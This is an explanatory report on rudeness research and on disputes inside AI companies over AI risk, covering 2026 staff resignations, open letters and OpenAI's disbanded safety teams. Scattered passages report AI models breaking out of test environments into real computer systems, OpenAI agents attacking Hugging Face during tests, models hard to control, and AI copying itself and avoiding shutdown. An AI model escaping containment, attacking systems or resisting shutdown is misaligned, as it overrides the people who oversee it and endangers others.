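An insult can affect people who were never present. *Catching rudeness is like catching a cold* (Foulk, Woolum and Erez, 2015) argues that a single episode of rudeness is enough to spread it, and that anyone can pass it on. The researchers followed 90 graduate students who practised negotiating with a series of classmates, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study finds workplace rudeness is contagious* (2015). Students who rated their first partner as rude were more likely to be rated rude by later partners.

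That study alone could not rule out the simpler explanation that irritable people both notice rudeness more and behave more rudely. A laboratory experiment offered better evidence. Participants watched a video of a workplace exchange and then answered an email from an invented customer. Those who had seen a rude exchange were more likely to reply rudely. Scientific American's *Rude Behavior Spreads Like a Disease* suggests that people pick up rudeness from peers and customers without meaning to. A safety researcher who has just left a hostile meeting might write a sharp message to an engineer on another team whose help she needs.

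### How far to trust the experiments

Amir Erez, a management professor at the University of Florida, worked on all the experiments described so far. A research group that uses the same approach across experiments can build on its results but may also repeat its mistakes, so tests by other researchers matter.

Experiments on incivility have had mixed results. Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Incivility and Clinical Performance, Teamwork, and Emotions*, exposed some teams of nurses to an uncivil actor before they resuscitated a mannequin. The exposed teams did no worse on resuscitation, teamwork or a cognitive test. Yet 66 per cent of them broke protocol by giving two shocks, and none of the other teams did, according to *Interventions to Address Clinical Incivility in Nursing*, which reviews the trial. The trial measured several outcomes in at most 29 teams (58 nurses in teams of two to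 four), so other researchers would need to repeat the finding before anyone relied on it.

Michael Avesar, a children's intensive care doctor in Los Angeles, simulated a handover in which a dismissive colleague passed on a wrong diagnosis. MDedge's *What's the price of rude behavior in the hospital?* reports that experience seemed to matter more than rudeness in whether doctors challenged the diagnosis, although rudeness may have affected the trainees. Another trial, which tested anaesthesia trainees in a simulated operation at three American teaching hospitals, clearly supported Erez's view. Of the trainees with a courteous surgeon, 91 per cent performed at the expected level, compared with 64 per cent of those with a rude one. The two groups rated their own performance similarly, so people may not notice how much rudeness has affected their work.

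Riskin's sample is also small. The basic comparisons treat the 72 staff as separate cases, although the three people on each team influence each other. If each team counts once, the trial compares 13 teams with 11. A trial of that size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is larger than almost anything these experiments have found. Small trials that reach statistical significance tend to exaggerate the effect, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance. The direction of Riskin's result is therefore more credible than its size.

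The tasks were also short. Porath and Erez tested students within about an hour of the insult and said they did not know how long the effects would last. An investigation at an AI company can take weeks. A researcher may recover from one remark within hours, or years of practice may harden her, as Avesar suspected of experienced doctors. But repeated contempt from someone she can't avoid could do far more harm than a stranger's insult. The rude person in the hospital experiments was often an outsider, such as the visiting expert. In *Rudeness and Medical Team Performance* (2017), Riskin's follow-up with 39 teams, it was the baby's mother. Riskin and colleagues thought that rudeness from a medical colleague might have a stronger effect, but they did not test this.

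### Whether blunt criticism is different

Some researchers defend harsh criticism because it exposes weak work quickly. A safety team has good reason to want weak work exposed, since a dangerous model could be released if people are too polite to point out a faulty test. If the rudeness experiments showed that harsh criticism damages work, the team would face a difficult choice between kindness and accuracy.

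The trial by Riskin and colleagues compared contempt with ordinary courtesy, and no group received severe but accurate criticism of its work. The researchers wrote the expert's insults to avoid any reference to the team's performance. He belittled Israeli medicine in general and gave the staff no information they could use. He told the neutral teams that he hoped they would improve and learn from the workshop, which implied room for improvement.

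The experiment with the supposed professor comes closest to separating the effect of a rebuke's content from the effect of its contempt. Both groups had missed the sign, and both learned where to go. The professor also let one group know that she considered them lazy and inconsiderate, and that group solved two fewer anagrams out of ten. Her contempt hurt their performance without giving them any useful information. But she did not point out the mistake to the group she treated politely, so the experiment cannot show whether a plain "you missed the sign" would have been harmless.

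A better test would give three groups the same error to find. One group would be told "this analysis is wrong, because you counted the failed runs twice", another would be told the same thing followed by "as anyone competent would have seen", and the third would be told nothing. Until someone runs that test, the evidence justifies removing the contempt but not softening the criticism. The researcher in the imagined team needs to hear that her test missed the false reports, but being called incompetent won't help her fix it.

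Listeners may still take criticism of the work personally. Cooper and colleagues found that rudeness had less effect on anchoring when people took another person's perspective or worked through the information in more detail. This suggests that people can limit some of the harm from rude remarks they cannot prevent.

### Hostility between AI researchers

None of these experiments tested AI researchers, and very little research has measured hostility among them. Individual accounts, including those of OpenAI's leadership crisis in November 2023, can establish that people fell out, but they seldom show whether colleagues then shared less information or searched less widely for explanations. We would need that evidence to apply the rudeness research to AI researchers.

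Hostility between camps in the wider debate is easier to see, because much of it is in print. AI ethics researchers mostly study harm that existing systems do, such as discrimination and the exploitation of workers. AI safety researchers pay more attention to catastrophic misuse and the loss of human control. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors on an influential critique of language models replied that the letter distracted people from actual harms. Gebru and Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), which traces the pursuit of human-level AI to a group of ideologies with roots in eugenics.

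That is an argument about intellectual history that readers can check against the evidence, but a safety researcher could easily hear it as an accusation about her character. Critics on the opposite side also attack safety researchers' motives, as when David Sacks accused Jack Clark of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. In both disputes, people confuse whether a risk is real with whether the person describing it is honest, and answering one question does not answer the other.

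Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller measured the separation between the safety and ethics camps in *Mind the Gap!* (2025), using 6,442 papers from 12 conferences. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and roughly 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two camps. This separation could come from different training, methods and funding, without any ill will. But the exchange between the camps depends on a small number of people. If contempt drove even a few of them to stop working with the other side, each camp could lose much of its access to what the other had learned.

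## How do staff at AI developers handle disagreement about how dangerous AI is?

Two colleagues can agree about a test result and still disagree about what their company should do. Suppose a new model breaks out of its test environment in 2 of 100 runs. Ines and Paul, who both work on safety, trust that figure. They agree that three more months of work would remove four-fifths of the danger, and that a rival's rushed model would be twice as dangerous as theirs is now. Both would support a delay if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

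Ines and Paul disagree about two things that the test didn't measure. Ines thinks that releasing the model now carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, while Paul puts it at 0.01 per cent. Ines thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival would respond to a delay by rushing out its own model, while Paul thinks the chance is 60 per cent.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe from releasing now and *q* the chance that a rival rushes. After a delay, their own model carries a risk of 0.2*p*, and the rival's model adds 2*pq*. The delay therefore cuts the risk by *p* − 0.2*p* − 2*pq*, or *p*(0.8 − 2*q*). The table shows this reduction in percentage points for each pair of beliefs.

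| Chance of catastrophe if released now | 10% chance that a rival rushes | 60% chance that a rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6 lower | 0.4 higher |
| 0.01% | 0.006 lower | 0.004 higher |

Ines's beliefs are in the top left and Paul's in the bottom right. Only hers justify the delay. If Paul came to share her view of the rival, he would agree that waiting makes the world safer, but not by enough to be worth it. Ines would oppose the delay more strongly than Paul does if she shared his view of the rival, because she thinks the danger is so large. Someone who argues against a delay may therefore be the person most afraid of AI. Running the escape test another thousand times would not settle their disagreement about the danger or about the rival.

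### Whether argument brings estimates closer

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion would bring estimates of *p* closer together. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were "concerned" experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. The 11 "sceptics" were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests.

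The participants spent eight weeks reading, writing forecasts and talking online and by video. Sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and concerned participants a median of 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

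Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans by 2100 at the thinking involved in almost all economically important work. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

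The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. The concerned participants' top questions were mostly about progress in alignment, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power.

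The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what had happened to large mammals when humans, a more intelligent species, reached their continent.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so most colleagues at an AI company probably disagree less. The participants also had no joint decision to make, and agreeing on a decision can be easier than agreeing on a probability. One sceptic thought that a 1 per cent chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy as a 25 per cent chance, because both were far too high. Still, the result is discouraging for managers who hope that more discussion will settle how dangerous AI is.

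### Exit, voice and loyalty before 2026

Employees who still think their company is taking too much risk can leave or try to change it by objecting. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He described loyalty as an attachment that makes people slower to leave and more willing to object.

Hirschman thought that managers listen more carefully to people who could leave. He also saw a danger in easy exit, because those who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organization loses their criticism, which is the best it gets. A researcher who quits an AI company would still suffer in a catastrophe that its models caused. When leaving doesn't protect people from the harm, Hirschman argued, the real choice is between objecting from inside and objecting from outside.

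Amodei left OpenAI with a few colleagues in 2020, as Mint recounts, and seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (2026), they left because they were concerned that OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety. The split gave worried researchers another place to work, though it also added a competitor to OpenAI.

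In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The signatories included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, who had helped remove Altman. Altman returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

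The signatures don't show what 700 employees thought about the danger of AI, because the board did not cite a particular safety problem and employees had other reasons to sign, including loyalty to Altman and a planned sale of their shares. People still often describe the outcome as a defeat for the cautious side, since some of the directors were known for their concern about AI risk. The episode does show how much power staff have when nearly all of them threaten to leave together. Those who left OpenAI over safety in 2024, such as Jan Leike, had less power because there were far fewer of them.

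### Resignations and letters in 2026

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had joined in August 2023, according to *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Landymore reports in *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* that Sharma had led the Safeguards Research Team since it formed in early 2025. His work included defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter their users.

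In a letter he posted online, Sharma wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The American Bazaar took this as a hint that Anthropic's actions differ from what it says. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reports that he said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Sharma also wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He did not name a decision he opposed in any of these remarks, so critics of his managers had nothing specific to ask them to change.

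The largest collective statement came on 28 July, when employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. The list of signatories, which GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330 and Google 191.

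Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports an estimate that 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter by that evening, against 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind. The percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. The differences between companies may also reflect where the organisers had the most friends.

Company leaders also signed the statement, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down. Zvi thinks the wording was skilful because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger is or whether it is time to act. The signatories' comments support this. Dean Ball of OpenAI did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, while his colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently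 want one, or even an indefinite ban on AI development.

Ines and Paul could also both have signed. An agreement that also bound the rival would make a rushed release less likely, whichever of them is right about the chance of catastrophe. A public list of signatories may also change minds. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their views on AI risk.

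Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected that the signatories had played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it immediately, and nobody would open a statement by praising the better commutes. Zvi shares some of this criticism but thinks the statement had to be vague to get so many signatures. Because it is vague, politicians who read it cannot tell how frightened the signatories are.

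Jacob Coxon, who had signed it, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and not on a safety research team. His post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that earlier critics had made much the same argument but attracted less attention.

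According to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have gained any of its shares, though he still held shares in OpenAI. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but feared it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he also objected to private companies making this decision alone.

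Two of Coxon's senior colleagues backed him publicly and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads work on supervising models that may outsmart their supervisors, said that more senior employees were generally more worried. Both replies appear in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the chance far lower. Hubinger and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about whether a worried person should stay.

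Other employees began to organise. The Irish Times describes discussions in office channels and encrypted chats and at private dinners. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, a group meant to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. She encouraged employees who stayed to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

By November some staff were questioning whether to train new models at all. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any the public could use, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted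 the companies to stop training new models.

One possible compromise was for companies to use their most powerful models only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training. The summer's incidents support this view. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running inside OpenAI's own tests.

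Mills describes disagreement among researchers as well as between employees and executives, although The New Voice of Ukraine summarised her report as a split between rank-and-file researchers and executives. Several employees told her that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Her report establishes that people at both companies were seriously discussing an end to training. She does not name her sources, some of whom worked outside the two companies, or say how many held each view or wanted training to end.

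### The arguments for leaving, staying and continuing

A researcher who resigns can speak without a manager's permission and is easier to believe. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the criticism that such warnings are marketing. Resignations also put pressure on an employer. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies fear their staff will decide the companies are the villains, because that would make it harder to hire and keep good people. He wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit in public.

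Another, simpler reason to leave is to stop contributing to something one believes is wrong. This applies more to a pretraining researcher like Coxon, whose work makes models more powerful, than to a safety researcher like Hubinger, whose departure would leave the company with one fewer person to check them. If the people who leave are also the most worried, their replacements will probably be less inclined to object, as Hirschman feared.

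People who stay keep their access to unreleased models and can object before a decision is made, when objections are most useful. They may also be hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers are so scarce that companies have offered some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher whom competitors would quickly hire can contradict an executive at less risk to herself. But this power depends on managers believing she might leave, so she loses much of it if she announces that she will always stay.

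Staying has moral drawbacks too. If Hubinger is right about the danger, he is using his skills to help a company that might kill everyone, and his reputation may reassure outsiders. The writer Cal Newport said in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found the replies from people who had stayed more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Those who stay usually also own shares, and it is hard for anyone to be sure that this doesn't affect their reasoning.

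Executives argue for continuing to develop AI mainly because their rivals would, though many share their staff's fears. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a consensus that the industry may need to slow down, but that no company can do so alone without losing ground. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Executives also warn that China could overtake the United States.

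This argument is only as strong as its estimate of what rivals would do. In the example, the delay reduces the danger as long as the chance of a rival rushing is below 40 per cent. Coxon, who has worked at both companies, told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pressing ahead. He may be wrong, but executives have an interest in believing that the fear is warranted, since it lets them do what investors want. Anthropic's delay in training its next model shows that a company can slow down alone for a short time.

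The obvious solution is for competitors to slow down together, but the companies fear that this would break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework immediately, in a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published. Their support would not protect a company from a federal lawsuit. Antitrust law is a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself.

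The last argument, which Anthropic made in its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, is that safety research needs frontier models, the most capable ones in existence. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers who study weaker ones could miss them. This is a good reason to give safety researchers access to the best models, but a weaker reason to train the next one. If Mills's sources are right, both companies already have models they cannot reliably control, so their researchers have plenty to study.

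One commentator Zvi quotes used to think a slowdown was pointless. He changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew, and he now thinks an extra six months might determine the outcome.

### Which decisions followed staff pressure

Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 is the clearest case of employees changing a decision. About nine-tenths of the staff threatened to quit unless the board met a specific demand, and they got most of what they wanted within days. Investors were pressing for the same result, so the employees were not the only cause, but the board could hardly have run the company without them.

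The evidence from 2026 is weaker. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers had openly criticised it. The timing doesn't show that the criticism was his reason. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

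An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different explanation, saying that the company welcomed internal debate but that what it was seeing in its own technology ultimately drove its policy positions. Curi's sources offer another, that executives adapted to a growing political backlash and wanted to shape rules they could no longer prevent. These explanations are compatible, and each comes from people who have a reason to prefer it. Employees want to feel that their efforts matter, and a company negotiating with governments does not want to look as if its staff are in charge. One source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, which suggests that outsiders could see the researchers' influence, although a frustrated negotiator may exaggerate it.

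Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace four days after Coxon resigned, but he had already signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and Altman was talking publicly about the need to slow down the day after its release. Coxon may have affected the timing or the tone, but nothing on the public record shows that he changed either man's mind.

The companies seem to have paused work more because of accidents than because of arguments from staff. PBS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some evaluations in the summer after their models broke out of test environments and into real computer systems. This was before Coxon resigned. Anthropic later delayed training its next model, and its spokesperson told Mills that this was to allow more security work. Employees may have argued for these measures in private, but the incidents alone would have given managers enough reason to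 take them.

Staff also have difficulty opposing plans they don't know about. Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately until it leaked. As he reads it, the bill would have let only the Commerce Secretary ask a court to halt the training of a dangerous model, and it would have removed many of the states' powers over AI companies. He complains that the secrecy made it very hard for anyone inside or outside Anthropic to object. After heavy criticism online, Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that limited state laws. Wiblin thought the promised changes were too small and urged employees to keep up the pressure.

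## What have internal disputes cost safety teams in computing power, staff and publications?

Researchers who lose an argument with their managers can also lose computing power, colleagues and the freedom to publish. The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which lasted about ten months.

### The pledge of 20 per cent

OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 and asked it to work out how people could control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. The company said such a system might try to kill or enslave people, and that it did not yet know how to prevent this. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. To show that it took the problem seriously, OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

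For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. One of them said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent. The table shows three interpretations this person thought possible, each as a percentage of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Possible reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
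|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| A fifth spread evenly over four years | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| A fifth in total, with most of it at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 |

On the first reading, the team would get four times as much as on the second. On the third, OpenAI could give the team 1 per cent in the first year and still say it was keeping the promise. All three readings refer to the chips OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be only 10 per cent of the total after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. OpenAI had therefore promised less than the 20 per cent figure might suggest, and the team had no agreed number to hold it to.

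### Refused requests and Leike's resignation

OpenAI allocates computing power through a budget it reviews every quarter. Between reviews, researchers can ask for extra, or "flex", compute. Kahn's sources said that the Superalignment team's regular share never came close to 20 per cent, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

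In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than themselves. But according to one source, the shortage of chips held up more ambitious ideas. Nobody can know what testing those ideas would have shown, so the harm from a refused request is hard to measure.

The dispute at the top of OpenAI may have made the shortage worse. Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never went back to work after Altman's return. Five of Kahn's sources said the team then found it harder to get chips. Sutskever had been its only member with enough influence to argue for its share. But one source said the team had been short of chips from the start. Both accounts could be partly true, since the dispute could have worsened a shortage that began in the summer, even though it couldn't have caused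 it. Only OpenAI's internal records would show how much changed.

The argument over chips was a process conflict, but Leike traced it to a deeper disagreement about what the company should be doing. He resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* quotes posts in which he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time. He said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute for crucial research. He did not complain of personal hostility. He ended by telling the colleagues he was leaving that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Fortune, 2024).

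OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs at the company. It said it was "integrating the group more deeply across its research efforts". Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, publicly thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and a close link between safety research and work on making models more capable. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theorising about future ones.

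A reasonable argument for this approach is that safety researchers who work beside the people building a model may notice problems sooner and can test their ideas on a real system. But a separate team has a leader who can argue for its needs and a budget that people can compare with what the company promised. After OpenAI spread the researchers across other teams, it was unclear who could claim the 20 per cent.

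### Where the people and their research went

By mid-May 2024, Transformer had counted eight people with known concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI. Besides Sutskever and Leike, they included two Superalignment researchers reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. Another was Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work.

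The departures continued after the team closed. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety were still there. If a company normally lost a fifth of its staff each year, a group of 30 would lose about four people in eight months, but Kokotajlo's figures imply that about 14 left. The figures are one former employee's estimate and don't include anyone OpenAI hired as a replacement. Kokotajlo thought that people were "individually giving up" but could not speak for everyone who had left.

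Transformer looked at ten people who had contributed to OpenAI's December 2023 announcement of grants for Superalignment research, excluding administrative and communications staff. Only three still worked at OpenAI in May 2024, and Goldman lists one of them, Collin Burns, among those who had left by August.

Some of the research continued elsewhere. Kokotajlo said that some who stayed had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic, while Sutskever started his own company. OpenAI's competitors therefore gained some of what it lost. But people who left needed time to start again without OpenAI's internal models.

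OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial. It had created a safety and security committee in May and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. These changes gave safety more attention at the top of the company but did not replace the researchers who had left.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

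In October 2024 OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised executives and the board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, was leaving after more than six years at the company. Teams under him had started OpenAI's programme of testing by outside experts and led the work on its first system cards, which describe a model's risks and safeguards.

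In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage gave three reasons for leaving. He wanted more freedom to choose and publish his research, he wanted to be less biased about the industry, and he felt he had already told OpenAI's leaders much of what they needed to hear. He wrote that no leading AI company was ready for AGI, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. He still recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

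OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, and spread the other staff among various teams. Pamela Mishkin, the former employee who announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff in 2026, had led the economists. A spokesperson praised Brundage and said independent research would let him have a wider impact. In the statement Meyer quotes, the spokesperson did not explain why OpenAI broke up the team.

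Meyer suggests that Brundage left for an ordinary reason. Fast-growing technology companies often hire senior people above early employees, who then lose part of their jobs. Brundage's role had narrowed as OpenAI hired several experienced political and policy staff, and losing his economists to Chatterji may have finally led him to leave. Meyer is guessing, and Brundage did not respond to his questions. But OpenAI offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his independent work, which makes a bitter quarrel seem less likely.

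Brundage was transferring some of his team's projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI closed that team too, in early 2026. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team's seven employees all moved to other teams, and Achiam became the company's "chief futurist". *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’* (Panda, 2026) describes the change as a restructuring and reports that Achiam saw his new role as helping to ensure that AGI benefits everyone.

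Despite its name, the team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, not to do technical research on alignment. TechCrunch, as quoted by Ftrain, described its task as communicating that mission to the public and to employees. Its closure is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was cutting technical safety research. Of the three closures, only Superalignment's followed a known fight over resources.

Even a friendly reorganisation disrupts work. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) cites research by Ali and colleagues on people who work on AI ethics inside companies, which found that reorganisations disrupt a team's institutional memory and its most important relationships. Anyone who followed a project from AGI Readiness to Mission Alignment would have had to change teams again about 16 months later, and perhaps persuade a new manager that the project was worth continuing.

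### Staffing and time at other companies

Studies of other companies can help show whether OpenAI is unusual. Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies, dating from 2019 to August 2025, that show what the low priority of safety and fairness work means in practice.

Many of the studies describe teams as severely understaffed, partly because companies prefer to assign engineers to building models. Product teams often set the schedule, so testers may have time for only a superficial check when they would have learned more from a longer one. Managers often resist safety work that would cost money or delay a launch.

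Shortages can then cause teams to lose more staff. People in several studies said that colleagues had avoided this kind of work for projects with better resources. Those who stayed often had to do more than their formal job required, and some burned out. This resembles Kokotajlo's description of people giving up one by one, but these companies had not been through a crisis like OpenAI's.

Conditions have improved in some ways, as studies since 2023 have found more dedicated jobs, more routine testing and more formal rules than earlier ones did. Deng and colleagues caution that most of the research is about older kinds of AI, and they call for studies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A complaint that appears in most of the studies may not apply to most companies. Researchers who interview people responsible for this work will also mostly hear their side of any argument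 about resources.

Ren and colleagues studied red-teaming, which means attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. They interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. Most were in their twenties, more than half had less than a year's experience, and five were university researchers.

Eleven participants said testing began only after the software was complete, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Fixing a serious flaw at that stage means redoing finished work and perhaps postponing the launch. One participant said that on the fifth day of testing his boss hinted that the attackers should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another, who had tested weather-forecasting software, found that his team could switch off the sensors that supplied its data. Managers eventually ordered the attacks to stop, even though the defenders could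 not fix the weakness.

The testers acting as attackers were often outnumbered and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another team consisted of four part-time interns. An engineer at an e-commerce company said the company aimed to be the second-worst in the industry at complying with safety rules, because regulators would be more interested in the worst.

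These accounts come from a small group, and most concern harmful content in consumer products rather than the catastrophic risks that worried the Superalignment team. But late testing also happens at leading developers. OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch in 2024, according to Fortune's sources, whom Meyer cites.

Neither Deng and colleagues nor Ren and colleagues compared the same teams before and after a dispute, so they can't show how much a team lost because of the dispute. But their findings suggest that safety work is often short of staff and time even when a company's leaders have not fallen out. This makes it more plausible that the Superalignment team had trouble getting chips before November 2023, as Kahn's dissenting source said.

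### Limits on publication

Safety researchers also need their employer's permission to publish, and three former OpenAI employees have described this as a problem. Brundage's account is the most measured. He had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules and thought some limits were reasonable for a company. But OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he could not publish on all the subjects he considered important, and he wrote that the constraints had "become too much". Meyer reports this as a complaint about increasingly restrictive limits on what Brundage could say, which goes further than Brundage's post. The post does not describe anyone changing or suppressing a finding.

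Kokotajlo made a more serious accusation. He told Goldman that people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI faced a "chilling effect", and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained more influence over what was appropriate to publish. Goldman's article does not name a paper that these staff stopped, and OpenAI's reply to her did not address the accusation.

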